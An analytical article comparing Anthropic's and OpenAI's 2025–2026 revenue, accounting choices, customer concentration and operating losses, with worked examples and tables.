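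If the 900% compares one third quarter with the next, customers from the third quarter of 2025 increased their quarterly spending from $1.4 billion to about $12.4 billion, nearly three-quarters of the latest quarter's revenue. Most of Anthropic's growth would then have come from existing customers spending more, which is a good sign.

Net revenue retention of 900% is weaker evidence that customers stay. Ten customers who each spend $1 million would produce that figure if five left and the other five increased their spending to $18 million each. A measure that counted only losses would be better evidence of durability. The 900% also covers a year in which many businesses used coding agents heavily for the first time, a change each business can make only once.

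The number of large customers has grown just as fast. More than 11,900 customers brought in at least $100,000 each over the previous twelve months, up from about 950 a year earlier. Rijo adds that more than 1,900 of them spent over $1 million and about 250 spent over $10 million. Customers above $100,000 contributed $26.1 billion, or 74% of the twelve-month total. The rest came from about 40 million smaller customers, who paid an average of around $230, close to the price of a year's basic subscription.

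A broad customer base makes Anthropic less vulnerable to the loss of any one buyer. But the number of customers in the $100,000 group has risen partly because existing customers are spending more, which the retention figure already measures. A customer who spent $12,000 in the first year and nine times as much in the second joins the group without being a new customer. The two figures therefore support each other less than they seem to.

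The main evidence on the other side is that Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth fell from 144% in the second quarter of 2026 to 47% in the third. Large companies nearly always grow more slowly in percentage terms, but Anthropic's growth also slowed in dollars, from $6.8 billion of added quarterly revenue in the second quarter to $5.4 billion in the third. Mowshowitz blames data retention problems with Anthropic's model Fable and a period in which its models compared poorly with rivals', including OpenAI's Astra. In late October he expected growth to pick up in the fourth quarter. The October run rate, which Anthropic published two weeks later, is consistent with that prediction so far.

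The drop from 144% is also less unusual than it looks. Growth was 48% in the last quarter of 2025, almost the same as in the latest quarter, and then rose to 132%.

Forecasts vary widely because the record is so short. Cape Fear Advisors projected that Anthropic's revenue over the next year would be about $82 billion if the third quarter's slowdown continued, and about $193 billion at the slowest of eight growth rates it measured from the filing. It published these projections before Anthropic announced its October run rate, at which the company would earn $81 billion in a year with no further growth. The lower projection now looks cautious, though a fall in usage could still make it right.

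### The case for run rate

Despite these weaknesses, run rate can be a better guide than annual revenue. Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in 2025, to nearly $4.6 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026). That was still its latest audited annual figure when it went public in November 2026, but by then it was selling more than that in a single month. An investor relying on the audited figure would have underestimated the current pace of sales by a factor of almost 18.

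Revenue for the past twelve months is better, but for a company growing tenfold, it gives the smallest months the same weight as the latest ones. Multiplying the most recent quarter's revenue by four is better still, because it averages out unusual weeks and follows accounting rules, and the company can't choose the date. At the end of September, this figure was only about 5% below Anthropic's run rate, but in the first quarter, when growth was fastest, it was more than a third below it.

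Run rates can also show changes in growth sooner than quarterly revenue does. Anthropic's 47% growth in the third quarter compares the average of July to September with the average of April to June, so much of it reflects increases that had happened by July. Growth in the run rate had slowed to 4% or 5% a month by late summer, a much sharper slowdown than the quarterly figure implied. The October run rate then pointed to a recovery in growth months before fourth-quarter accounts could confirm it. If sales hold at October's level, fourth-quarter revenue will be about 20% higher than third-quarter revenue.

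This early information is useful to a lab that contracts for computing capacity a year or more ahead, and to the suppliers and lenders who depend on its orders, because they all need to know what customers are using now.

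## Which sales count as a lab's own revenue?

When a customer buys Claude through a cloud company such as Amazon, the cloud company keeps part of the price, but Anthropic counts the full price as revenue. OpenAI has counted only a 20% share of what Microsoft's cloud customers pay for OpenAI's models. A $100 sale through a cloud partner could add $100 to Anthropic's revenue but only $20 to OpenAI's. In 2026 the two companies disagreed publicly about whether this difference made Anthropic's revenue look too large.

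### Who controls the service

When a lab sells its models through a cloud company, the revenue it records under GAAP depends on who controls the service just before the customer receives it. If the lab does, it is the "principal" and records the full price as revenue and the cloud company's cut as an expense, which is called gross reporting. If the cloud company does, the lab is its supplier and records only what the cloud company pays it as revenue, which is called net reporting.

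The rules list three signs of control: being mainly responsible for providing what the customer was promised, bearing the loss if stock or capacity goes unsold, and setting the price. A travel website that buys 100 hotel rooms in advance and resells them at its own prices is usually a principal, while one that passes bookings to the hotel for a 15% commission is an agent. Collecting the customer's money is weak evidence of control, because agents often do that too.

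Suppose a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use a lab's model. The cloud company keeps $20 and passes $80 to the lab. The lab spends $40 on inference for this customer and $25 on everything else. Under gross reporting, the lab could record the cloud company's $20 as marketing or as a cost of revenue.

| $ | Gross, fee in marketing | Gross, fee in cost of revenue | Net |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Revenue | 100 | 100 | 80 |
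| Cost of revenue | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| Gross profit | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| Gross margin | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Cloud company's fee, in marketing | 20 | – | – |
| Other costs | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Operating profit | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Operating margin | 15% | 15% | 19% |

The lab earns $15 and receives the same cash in all three cases. But gross reporting makes its revenue 25% higher, and recording the fee as marketing also gives it the highest gross margin of the three. These differences matter because investors often value young companies at a multiple of revenue and use gross margin to compare them with software firms.

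### Anthropic's sales through cloud companies

Anthropic reports its cloud sales gross and records the fees that cloud marketplaces keep as an expense, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, First Read* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO* reports that Anthropic does this for sales through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and lists the fees under sales and marketing. The first column of the table shows this method.

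Reuters obtained Anthropic's confidential draft prospectus in September 2026 and worked out how much Anthropic sold through Amazon and Google and how much it paid them in distribution fees. *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, an article by Long (龙) on a Chinese financial news site, gives Reuters' figures. In 2025 these sales were about $2.16 billion, or 47% of Anthropic's revenue, up from 32% in 2024 and 11% in 2023. The fees were about $351 million, or 16 cents per dollar of these sales.

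Deducting those fees would have lowered Anthropic's 2025 revenue by 7.7%, from $4.585 billion to about $4.23 billion. That is within the 6–10% range a person familiar with Anthropic's finances had given earlier, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026). Microsoft began offering Claude to its cloud customers only in November 2025, so its fees can hardly have changed that year's result.

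Anthropic argues that it is the principal because it sets the price and is responsible for delivering the service. The research firm SemiAnalysis describes contracts that support this. Amazon sends the invoice, but Anthropic is the seller, and Amazon earns one fee for the servers and another for distribution. The arrangement is also meant to give Amazon little or no access to the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, which would make it hard to argue that Amazon controls the model. Kahn reports that Anthropic owes much of its future compute bill even if customers use little, a risk like the one a shop takes on unsold stock.

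As cloud sales grow as a share of the total, Anthropic keeps a smaller share of its revenue. When a customer switches from buying directly to buying through Amazon, Anthropic's revenue stays the same, but at the 2025 rate it gives up 16 cents of each dollar.

### OpenAI's revenue share with Microsoft

OpenAI and Microsoft have paid each other shares of revenue, both at 20%, so press reports about "the 20%" are easy to misread.

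OpenAI pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue and, according to The Decoder, reports its revenue before deducting that share. If a ChatGPT subscriber pays $20, OpenAI records $20 in revenue and owes Microsoft $4. Recording the full $20 fits the control test because OpenAI runs ChatGPT and sets its price.

Microsoft has also sold OpenAI's models to its own cloud customers and paid OpenAI 20% of the proceeds. OpenAI recorded only that share as revenue. Microsoft had a licence to the models, ran them on its own servers and dealt with the customers, so it had a much stronger claim to be the principal than Amazon has with Claude. Because Microsoft also paid for the inference, OpenAI's $20 from a $100 sale was nearly all gross profit, while Anthropic has to pay for servers out of the $84 it keeps.

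The two companies have changed these terms twice. In October 2025, as part of OpenAI's restructuring, they agreed that OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until an expert panel confirmed that OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most valuable work as well as people. OpenAI could also spread the payments over a longer period. In April 2026 they removed the condition about artificial general intelligence. OpenAI now pays the same percentage through 2030, up to a cap on the total, and Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its sales. At OpenAI's autumn 2026 run rate of about $50 billion, a 20% share would be about $10 billion a year until the payments reached the cap.

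The April agreement should have ended most of the sales that OpenAI reported net, although in September Axios still said that OpenAI reports some partner sales net. OpenAI has also recently adopted an arrangement with Amazon like Anthropic's, according to SemiAnalysis. If the contracts are similar enough, OpenAI may have to report those sales gross, and the two labs' methods would converge.

### The $8 billion dispute

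In spring 2026 Anthropic's run rate passed $30 billion, while OpenAI's was about $25 billion. Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, argued in a memo that the gap came from accounting. According to Enterprise DNA, a data-training company, she estimated that Anthropic's figure was closer to $22 billion on a comparable basis, which would be about $8 billion, or 27%, below the reported figure. Anthropic told CNBC that it reports gross revenue because it is the principal in the disputed sales. It also said that it follows established accounting standards, as Long reports.

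Semafor also reported a discrepancy of up to $8 billion, but its source meant the amount OpenAI would add to its own run rate by reporting gross. If both labs had reported gross, OpenAI's run rate would have been $33 billion and Anthropic's $30 billion. If both had reported net, OpenAI's would have been $25 billion and Anthropic's, on Dresser's estimate, $22 billion. OpenAI would have been $3 billion ahead in both cases, but the gross comparison requires evidence about OpenAI's sales and the net comparison requires evidence about Anthropic's.

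Anthropic's accounts don't support subtracting $8 billion from its run rate. Deducting its partners' fees at the 2025 rate, about 16 cents of every dollar sold through Amazon and Google, would lower a $30 billion run rate by about $2.3 billion. An $8 billion deduction would require fees of about 57 cents per dollar.

Dresser's estimate is easier to defend if it also allows for server costs. OpenAI received its 20% after Microsoft had paid to run the models, so one could subtract server costs from Anthropic's cloud sales too. This could bring the deduction much closer to $8 billion. But the result would be closer to gross profit than to revenue, and one would have to reduce Anthropic's costs as well as its sales.

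OpenAI's gain from gross reporting is harder to check. At a 20% share, gross reporting would add $8 billion to its run rate only if its partners were selling its models at a rate of $10 billion a year. OpenAI's audited accounts show only $303 million from Microsoft in 2025, according to Zitron. If all of this was OpenAI's share of cloud sales, Microsoft sold about $1.5 billion of its models that year, and gross reporting would have added about $1.2 billion to OpenAI's revenue. Fast growth could explain part of the difference. The $303 million may also leave out some of the share, or the $8 billion may be too high.

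Anthropic's filing shows how the company counts its cloud sales, and an outside auditor has accepted its 2025 accounts on that basis. OpenAI could still be right to count its own differently. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, told Axios that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions, depending on their contracts and the case they make to the SEC. From what is known of the contracts, both labs seem to have applied the rule reasonably to different deals. The SEC usually releases its correspondence with a company no sooner than 20 business days after a registration takes effect, so Anthropic's detailed argument may become public in mid-December 2026 at the earliest.

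### Sales to a lab's own investors

OpenAI's 2025 accounts also show $867 million in revenue from SoftBank, a Japanese technology group and one of OpenAI's largest shareholders. That amount and the $303 million from Microsoft, another large shareholder, make up 9% of OpenAI's revenue for the year.

Companies disclose such sales separately because GAAP requires them to report material dealings with related parties. Related parties include anyone who owns more than 10% of the votes or can significantly influence the company's management. The company must describe the relationship and give the amounts. It can claim that the terms were as good as those between unrelated parties only if it can support the claim.

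Sales to a lab's investors are a concern because an investor may gain more from a purchase than the product is worth to it. Suppose an investor owns 10% of a lab that the market values at 20 times its revenue, and spends $100 million on tokens it doesn't need. If the multiple holds, the lab's value rises by $2 billion and the investor's stake rises on paper by $200 million, twice what it spent.

A sale to an investor is ordinary trade if the investor pays what a similar customer would pay, uses what it buys, and would have bought it without owning shares. SoftBank has a plausible use for OpenAI's products, since its group includes a large mobile operator and the chip designer Arm. In February 2025 it said the group would spend $3 billion a year on these products. It paid less than a third of that in 2025, and an investor trying to inflate OpenAI's sales would probably have paid more. Still,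 outsiders can't be sure the sales were ordinary trade without knowing the prices or how much SoftBank's staff used the products.

The Microsoft payments are less worrying if they were OpenAI's share of cloud sales, because the final buyers would then have been Microsoft's customers, most of whom own no part of OpenAI.

GAAP also has a rule for deals that combine an investment with a purchase. Suppose a lab sells a customer shares worth $500 million for $400 million, in return for a promise to buy $300 million of tokens. The $100 million discount on the shares is in effect a discount on the tokens, so the lab should record only $200 million of revenue.

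Amazon and Google both own stakes in Anthropic and resell its Claude models, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*. Amazon's stake was worth about $74 billion on paper, according to Fortune (2026), citing an April company filing. Because both companies are resellers, the 47% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue that came through them was mostly their customers' money.

An investor that resells a lab's models has an extra reason to promote them, because higher sales raise the value of its stake. But Amazon and Google also sell their own models. In its draft prospectus, Anthropic presented these relationships as a competitive advantage but warned that they could create conflicts of interest. Long adds that the cloud companies can see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms, which could influence how much computing capacity they give it and how hard they promote Claude.

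The related-party label may not cover all such dealings. According to the cover of Anthropic's November filing, the company's strategic business partners are the main holders of its Class N shares, which generally carry no votes. A partner could therefore own a large part of the company without meeting the 10% voting test.

### How much depends on a few customers

Companies that file with the SEC must disclose when a single customer brings in 10% or more of revenue, though they needn't name it. Anthropic had two such customers in 2025, each accounting for 12%, or about $550 million. Some investors guessed that Anthropic's two largest customers were the coding tools Cursor and GitHub Copilot, The Information reported, as cited in *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (QbitAI, 2026). Both tools offer rival models alongside Claude, so if the guess was right, these customers could move their spending more easily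 than a company that had built its software around one model.

Anthropic depended less on its largest customers in 2026. Sacra reports that no customer accounted for more than 10% of its revenue in the first nine months. The five largest customers' share also seems to have fallen, from a little under 30% in the first half to 21% in the third quarter, if they were the same five throughout.

These percentages also depend on gross reporting. Because Anthropic is the principal, it treats the business that uses Claude as its customer, even if that business buys through Amazon. If the cloud companies were the principals, Amazon and Google would be Anthropic's customers. Together they would have accounted for about 43% of its 2025 revenue, with their fees deducted.

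Anthropic also relies on Amazon and Google to collect payments from customers. At the end of 2025, customers owed it $909 million, and the two companies were responsible for collecting 60% of that, up from 42% a year earlier. Anthropic warned in the draft prospectus that a dispute or delay could hurt its cash flow, even where it has a contract with the customer.

OpenAI probably depends less on a few buyers, since millions of people pay for ChatGPT. SoftBank and Microsoft each accounted for well under 10% of its revenue in 2025.

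### Putting two labs on the same basis

The biggest adjustment is for sales through cloud companies. The estimates below start from each lab's third-quarter revenue. They assume that Anthropic still made 47% of its sales through cloud companies and paid them 16% in fees, as in 2025. For OpenAI, they add $2 billion a quarter, based on the full $8 billion a year in Semafor's report. That is probably too high now that Microsoft has stopped sharing revenue from its sales with OpenAI.

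| Third quarter of 2026, $ billion | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---:|---:|
| As reported | 17.0 | 10 |
| Both gross | 17.0 | up to 12 |
| Both net | 15.7 | 10 |
| Anthropic's cloud sales at a 20% share | 10.6 | 10 |

Anthropic is ahead on every basis. The last row applies Microsoft's old terms with OpenAI to Anthropic's cloud sales, which nearly closes the gap. But under those terms the cloud company would also have paid for the inference, so a fair comparison would lower Anthropic's costs too.

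OpenAI's revenue should include the money it pays Microsoft, because those payments are a cost of doing business, though they reduce what OpenAI keeps from each sale. Comparing gross margins also requires knowing where each lab records its partners' fees. Run rates need little further adjustment for how they are calculated, because OpenAI also multiplies four weeks of revenue by 13, according to The Decoder.

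When a lab sells to its own investors, its revenue should be given as a range. OpenAI's 2025 revenue was $13.07 billion if its sales to two investors, SoftBank and Microsoft, were all ordinary trade, and $11.9 billion if none of them were.

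## How much do OpenAI and Anthropic lose, and on what?

OpenAI spent about $34 billion in 2025 and took in $13 billion in revenue, and its losses have grown since. Anthropic came close to covering its running costs in the first nine months of 2026, but it reported a net loss of $104 billion for the period, most of which was a non-cash accounting charge.

### OpenAI's costs in 2024 and 2025

The dollar figures below come from the audited accounts that Zitron obtained.

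| | 2024, $ billion | 2025, $ billion | 2024, share of revenue | 2025, share of revenue |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Revenue | 3.70 | 13.07 | 100% | 100% |
| Cost of revenue | 2.65 | 7.50 | 72% | 57% |
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 | 211% | 147% |
| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 | 30% | 44% |
| General and administrative | 0.91 | 1.57 | 25% | 12% |
| Total costs | 12.48 | 34.0 | 337% | 260% |
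| Operating loss | 8.78 | 20.92 | 237% | 160% |

Research made up 56% of OpenAI's spending in 2025 and was almost as large as the operating loss. Even excluding research, OpenAI's costs exceeded its revenue by $1.7 billion, compared with $1.0 billion in 2024.

Serving customers became more profitable, as gross margin rose from 28% to 43% and gross profit rose by $4.5 billion. But sales and marketing costs rose by $4.6 billion, which offset the whole gain. Those costs grew fivefold while revenue grew three and a half times, making them the only cost category whose share of revenue rose from the year before.

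Half of OpenAI's spending went to Microsoft.

| 2025, $ billion | OpenAI's total cost | Charged by Microsoft | Microsoft's share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cost of revenue | 7.50 | 6.05 | 81% |
| Research and development | 19.18 | 10.59 | 55% |
| Sales and marketing | 5.73 | 0.53 | 9% |
| General and administrative | 1.57 | 0.04 | 3% |
| Total | 34.0 | 17.2 | 51% |

Zitron thinks the $10.59 billion under research is most likely the cost of training models. Cape Fear Advisors point out that this means OpenAI pays much of its money to a company that owns part of it.

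The $17.2 billion probably includes some costs other than computing. OpenAI owes Microsoft 20% of its revenue, which would be about $2.6 billion for 2025. If OpenAI records that payment under cost of revenue, its gross margin would have been about 63% without it. Anthropic records its cloud partners' fees under sales and marketing, so the two labs' gross margins may not be comparable.

It is also unclear where OpenAI records the cost of serving free ChatGPT users. If it counted this as marketing, and Microsoft supplied most of the computing, Microsoft's share of the marketing bill should have been large, but it was only $0.53 billion. The leaked figures fit several explanations. Free users may cost little to serve, or other cloud companies may have served most of them. Or OpenAI may record most of the cost under another heading, such as cost of revenue, in which case its margin on paying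 customers was higher than 43%.

At the end of 2025, OpenAI still owed Microsoft $3.64 billion of these bills, equal to about 11 weeks of charges. Under GAAP, OpenAI records the expense when it uses the service, even if it pays later.

### Three figures for OpenAI's 2025 loss

Reports variously put OpenAI's loss for 2025 at $20.9 billion, $38.5 billion or $60.4 billion. All three figures come from the same accounts.

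| 2025 | $ billion |
|---|---:|
| Operating loss | 20.92 |
| Rise in the value of convertible interests and warrants | +41.55 |
| Interest and other items | −2.12 |
| **Net loss of the whole group** | **60.35** |
| Share of "noncontrolling members" | −17.87 |
| Share of "redeemable noncontrolling interests" | −3.95 |
| **Net loss attributable to OpenAI** | **38.53** |

The $60.4 billion includes both the operating loss and a charge on convertible interests and warrants. Convertible interests are stakes that turn into ordinary shares under agreed conditions, and warrants are rights to buy shares at a set price. Both became more valuable as OpenAI's value rose, and the company had to record the increase as a loss. Zitron attributes the charge to OpenAI's conversion from a non-profit to a for-profit company that year. The conversion may have affected the timing, but the size of the charge depended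 on how much the instruments had gained in value.

The $38.5 billion figure excludes the other investors' share of the loss. This exclusion only divides the loss among the owners, although Zitron describes it as removing costs. The same exclusion reduced the 2024 net loss from $8.84 billion to $5.09 billion.

OpenAI's losses seem to be growing much faster by some measures than by others. Zitron's headline says they rose nearly eightfold in 2025, which is correct for the loss attributable to the company. The operating loss rose 2.4 times, more slowly than revenue. Of the three measures, the operating loss is the best for judging the business because it doesn't depend on OpenAI's valuation or on who owns which part of the group.

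### Anthropic's operating result in 2026

Anthropic's operating losses were also larger than its revenue until recently. In the first half of 2025, it lost $2.1 billion on revenue of $1.2 billion, and compute alone cost more than its revenue, according to Nolan (2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). In the last quarter of 2025, Anthropic still brought in less than 70 cents for every dollar it spent on compute and infrastructure, but by the second quarter of 2026 it brought in $2.08, as Tully reports.

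The table combines figures from the filings as reported by Rijo, Sacra, Tully and Nolan. The first-quarter costs and operating result are the half-year figures minus the second-quarter figures.

| 2026, $ billion | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Nine months |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Revenue | 4.73 | 11.56 | 16.96 | 33.24 |
| Compute and infrastructure | 3.4 | 5.6 | 9.9 | 18.8 |
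| All other costs | 3.0 | 5.0 | 7.7 | 15.7 |
| Operating result | −1.67 | 0.97 | −0.57 | −1.26 |
| Operating margin | −35% | 8% | −3% | −4% |

Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Revenue rose by $5.4 billion between the two quarters, but costs rose by $6.9 billion, including $4.3 billion for compute.

The company attributed the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of compute bought under short-term commitments and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching its employees' donations to charity. It said the short-term compute "currently costs significantly more" than similar compute under its multi-year contracts.

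The $5.0 billion is the full price of the short-term compute, about half of Anthropic's compute bill for the quarter. Anthropic would have had to pay for most of it under long-term contracts too, so only the difference in price is an extra cost. "Significantly more" could mean many things:

| Short-term price compared with long-term price | Extra cost in the quarter, $ billion | Operating result without it, $ billion |
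|---|---:|---:|
| 13% higher | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| 25% higher | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 50% higher | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 100% higher | 2.5 | 1.9 |

A price difference of 13% would account for the whole operating loss, but the actual difference may have been much larger. If Anthropic had spent the same share of revenue on compute as in the second quarter, its third-quarter compute bill would have been about $1.7 billion lower. That would be consistent with short-term compute costing about 50% more. This estimate is rough because Anthropic may also have trained more models in the third quarter, probably had some short-term compute in the second, and cut its own prices, which raised compute's share of revenue.

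Anthropic probably needed short-term compute because its sales grew faster than it could have planned for. It usually contracts for capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and a year earlier its quarterly revenue was only $1.4 billion. Nolan reports that the company expects to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity as its dedicated infrastructure comes online. But Anthropic will have to pay for much of the new capacity even if demand falls.

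Without the donation charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of $1.4 billion instead of a loss. That is 8% of revenue, about the same margin as in the second quarter. The charge is non-cash, so the company is presumably donating shares, at existing shareholders' expense.

The $600 million that Anthropic lost to lower prices was also slightly more than the operating loss.

### How a rising share price became a net loss

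Anthropic's operating loss for the first nine months of 2026 was $1.26 billion, about 1% of its net loss of $104 billion. Sacra reports that $94.3 billion of the net loss came from changes in the value of convertible notes and other financing instruments.

As a simplified example, suppose investors lend a lab $1 billion by buying notes that convert into 100 million shares at $10 each.

1. The lab receives $1 billion in cash and records a debt of $1 billion to the noteholders.
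2. Other investors then buy shares in a new funding round at $25 each. The 100 million shares that the lab has promised to the noteholders are now worth $2.5 billion.
3. The lab raises the recorded debt to $2.5 billion. It has no new asset to match the increase, so it records a loss of $1.5 billion.
4. The notes convert. The lab issues the shares and no longer owes the noteholders anything.

| $ billion | After the loan | After the new funding round | After conversion |
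|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cash from the notes | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Debt to noteholders | 1.0 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| Effect on shareholders' equity | 0.0 | −1.5 | +1.0 |
| Loss recorded at this step | 0.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 |

The lab's cash doesn't change after the first step. When the notes convert, shareholders' equity (what the lab owns minus what it owes) rises by $2.5 billion. That makes up for the earlier loss and leaves equity $1 billion higher than before the deal, the same amount the investors paid. The lab doesn't report the recovery as a profit, so its income statements show only the loss.

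If the lab had instead sold those investors ordinary shares at $10, it would have received the same cash and issued the same number of shares, but the lab's later rise in value would have caused no loss. The charge depends on the kind of contract the lab used to raise money. If the share price had fallen before conversion, the lab would have recorded a gain, so a lab can report a profit this way even as its prospects get worse.

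Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026 and $965 billion in May. Nolan's article on the original filing puts the company's accounting charge for the first half of the year at $72.4 billion, and Sacra gives another $21.9 billion for the third quarter. Anthropic lost $42 billion in 2025, including a similar charge of $34 billion, according to a Reuters report cited by Dina (2026) in *'We must pay Google the difference'*.

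The operating loss and these charges leave about $8.5 billion of the nine-month net loss unexplained. This amount, more than six times the operating loss, must come from other items below the operating line, such as interest or tax. Nearly all of it arose in the first half, and neither Sacra nor the Associated Press breaks it down.

Investors on the other side of these contracts recorded gains. According to Fortune, Amazon reported $16.8 billion in pre-tax gains from its Anthropic holding in the first quarter of 2026, including $12.3 billion from revaluing the holding after a funding round. Cape Fear Advisors describe the investor's gain as a charge for the issuer. This is true of notes, but less so once they have converted into preferred stock, as some of Amazon's had, because Amazon can still record a gain when the stock rises in value, while Anthropic generally doesn't revalue its own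 shares.

Mowshowitz dismissed the first-half net loss because the notes were "already de facto converted". He is right that Anthropic was very unlikely to have to repay them in cash, but the third-quarter charge suggests that some had not formally converted by then. If the rest converted when Anthropic listed its shares in November, the fourth-quarter accounts should contain the last charge or gain on the notes.

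The charge does matter to existing shareholders, because in the example the lab gave up shares for $10 that were soon worth $25, and they would have kept more of the company if it had raised the money later. But if the lab had waited, it might have had too little compute to grow, and its shares might never have reached $25.

### What adjusted profit leaves out

Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, which leaves out share-based pay and donation matching, was −13% in the first quarter of 2026, 19% in the second and 15% in the third. On the same basis, Anthropic lost about $0.6 billion in the first quarter, then made about $2.2 billion in the second and $2.5 billion in the third.

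In the third quarter, adjustments of about $3.1 billion turned an operating loss of $0.57 billion into that $2.5 billion profit. Donation matching made up $2.0 billion of the adjustments, which leaves about $1.1 billion for share-based pay. Either adjustment alone would have produced a profit.

Excluding share-based pay brings profit closer to cash and can also avoid a distortion in timing. Start-ups often promise staff shares that they receive only if the company lists or is sold. Under GAAP, several years of that pay can then count as an expense in the quarter of the listing. If Anthropic has made such promises and lists in the fourth quarter of 2026, its operating result for that quarter could look much worse than its underlying performance.

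The main argument against the adjustment is that these shares pay for work the lab needs. At Anthropic, the $1.1 billion comes to about $200,000 in a single quarter for each of the 5,300 employees it had at the end of September.

The adjustment also favours labs that pay more in shares. Suppose two labs each pay a researcher $1 million a year. The first pays entirely in cash, and the second pays half in shares. They have the same operating cost under GAAP, but the second lab's adjusted profit is $500,000 higher.

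Share-based pay is a normal, recurring cost of running a frontier lab, so a fair measure of profit should subtract it. There is a better case for excluding the donation charge if it was unusually large in the third quarter, but if Anthropic regularly records charges of that size, they should count as costs too. Subtracting share-based pay but not the donations gives the $1.4 billion profit mentioned above, which is probably the best single estimate of how the business did that quarter.

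### The third quarter of 2026

OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter was about $13.5 billion including share-based pay, according to a Financial Times report cited in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026). Dina reported in November that documents seen by The Wall Street Journal showed an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. Articles don't always specify which measure they use. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) gives the $10.9 billion as OpenAI's operating losses without saying that it is adjusted.

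| Third quarter of 2026, $ billion | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---:|---:|
| Revenue | 10 | 16.96 |
| Total operating costs | 23.5 | 17.52 |
| Operating result | −13.5 | −0.57 |
| Operating margin | −135% | −3% |
| Adjusted operating result | −10.9 | about 2.5 |
| Adjusted operating margin | −109% | 15% |

OpenAI spent $2.35 for every dollar of revenue, and Anthropic spent $1.03. The Financial Times found that OpenAI's loss in that one quarter was larger than Anthropic's total operating losses since its founding in 2021.

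Neither column is audited, but Anthropic's figures come from its stock-market filing, while OpenAI's come from journalists who relied on documents and unnamed sources. OpenAI's adjusted loss and revenue are consistent with its reported margin of −109%, but nobody outside the company can check how it defines the adjusted loss or whether the $13.5 billion fully follows GAAP. The gap between the labs is so large that an error of several billion dollars wouldn't change which one lost more.

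Differences in how the labs count revenue explain very little of the gap between their financial results. If OpenAI counted its partners' sales in full, its revenue for the quarter might be as high as $12 billion. Its costs would rise as much as its revenue, so it would still have lost $13.5 billion, and its operating margin would be about −113%.

Anthropic's operating result was $12.9 billion better than OpenAI's. About $7 billion of the difference came from Anthropic's higher revenue and about $6 billion from its lower costs. Even with Anthropic's revenue and no added cost of serving more customers, OpenAI would have lost about $6.5 billion.

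No breakdown of OpenAI's 2026 costs is public, so it is harder to tell what the additional spending was for. In 2025, research made up 56% of its costs, and sales and marketing made up 17%. If those shares held in the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI spent about $13 billion on research and $4 billion on sales and marketing. Its research alone would then have cost more than all of Anthropic's compute, which came to $9.9 billion for both training models and serving customers. The shares may have changed since 2025, but research would still be a major cause of the loss unless its share had fallen a lot.

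The estimate below of the fees Anthropic pays cloud companies again uses the 2025 sales share and fee rate.

| Anthropic's costs, third quarter of 2026 | $ billion |
|---|---:|
| Compute and infrastructure | 9.9 |
| Donation matching | 2.0 |
| Fees to cloud companies | about 1.3 |
| Share-based pay | about 1.1 |
| Everything else, including salaries and other marketing | about 3.3 |
| Total | 17.5 |

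Anthropic spent about $3.3 billion on cash salaries, advertising, offices and all its remaining costs, less than OpenAI probably spent on sales and marketing alone. Part of the difference may be that Anthropic sells through cloud companies, which already have large sales teams and many business customers. Anthropic pays them mainly when they make a sale.

Free users are probably another large part of the explanation. More than a billion people used ChatGPT every week in August 2026, according to Sacra, and most of them paid nothing. Each question they ask costs OpenAI money. Anthropic has far fewer free users. Most of its revenue comes from metered use, so its costs and income tend to rise together.

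OpenAI has started to earn money from people who don't pay for ChatGPT by showing them advertisements. The ads began in February 2026, as Landymore notes, and by August the business had an annual revenue run rate of $1 billion. That is about $250 million a quarter, or 2% of the third-quarter operating loss. Advertising has grown quickly since August, but it would have to become many times larger to offset much of the loss. OpenAI's customer base is also becoming more like Anthropic's. OpenAI's president said in November that businesses now provide most of its revenue.

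Share-based pay is also higher at OpenAI. The difference between its operating loss and its adjusted loss was $2.6 billion, or 26% of revenue. If all of that was share-based pay, OpenAI paid its staff more than twice as much in shares as Anthropic did, but excluding that amount reduces OpenAI's loss by less than a fifth.

OpenAI's adjusted margin improved from −150% in the second quarter to −109% in the third, but its adjusted loss rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. Revenue increased by $3.3 billion and adjusted costs by about $4.1 billion, or about $1.24 for each extra dollar of revenue. As long as that figure stays above a dollar, OpenAI's loss will keep growing however fast its revenue does. At Anthropic, the figure was about 94 cents, despite its expensive short-term compute. A single quarter can be misleading, though, especially if a lab starts a large training run or cuts its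 prices.

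## What do the accounts of other frontier developers show?

SpaceX's AI division lost about $2 for every dollar of revenue in 2025. It probably made a small operating profit in the third quarter of 2026, after it began renting computing capacity to other AI companies. Zhipu and MiniMax, two Chinese developers that listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, lost several dollars for every dollar of revenue in 2025. Google and Meta also spend heavily on AI, but neither reports its AI profit or loss separately.

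### SpaceX's AI division

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, bought xAI in February 2026 and now calls the division "Super Intelligence". xAI makes the Grok models and owns the social network X, so the division's accounts cover both a frontier lab and a social media business.

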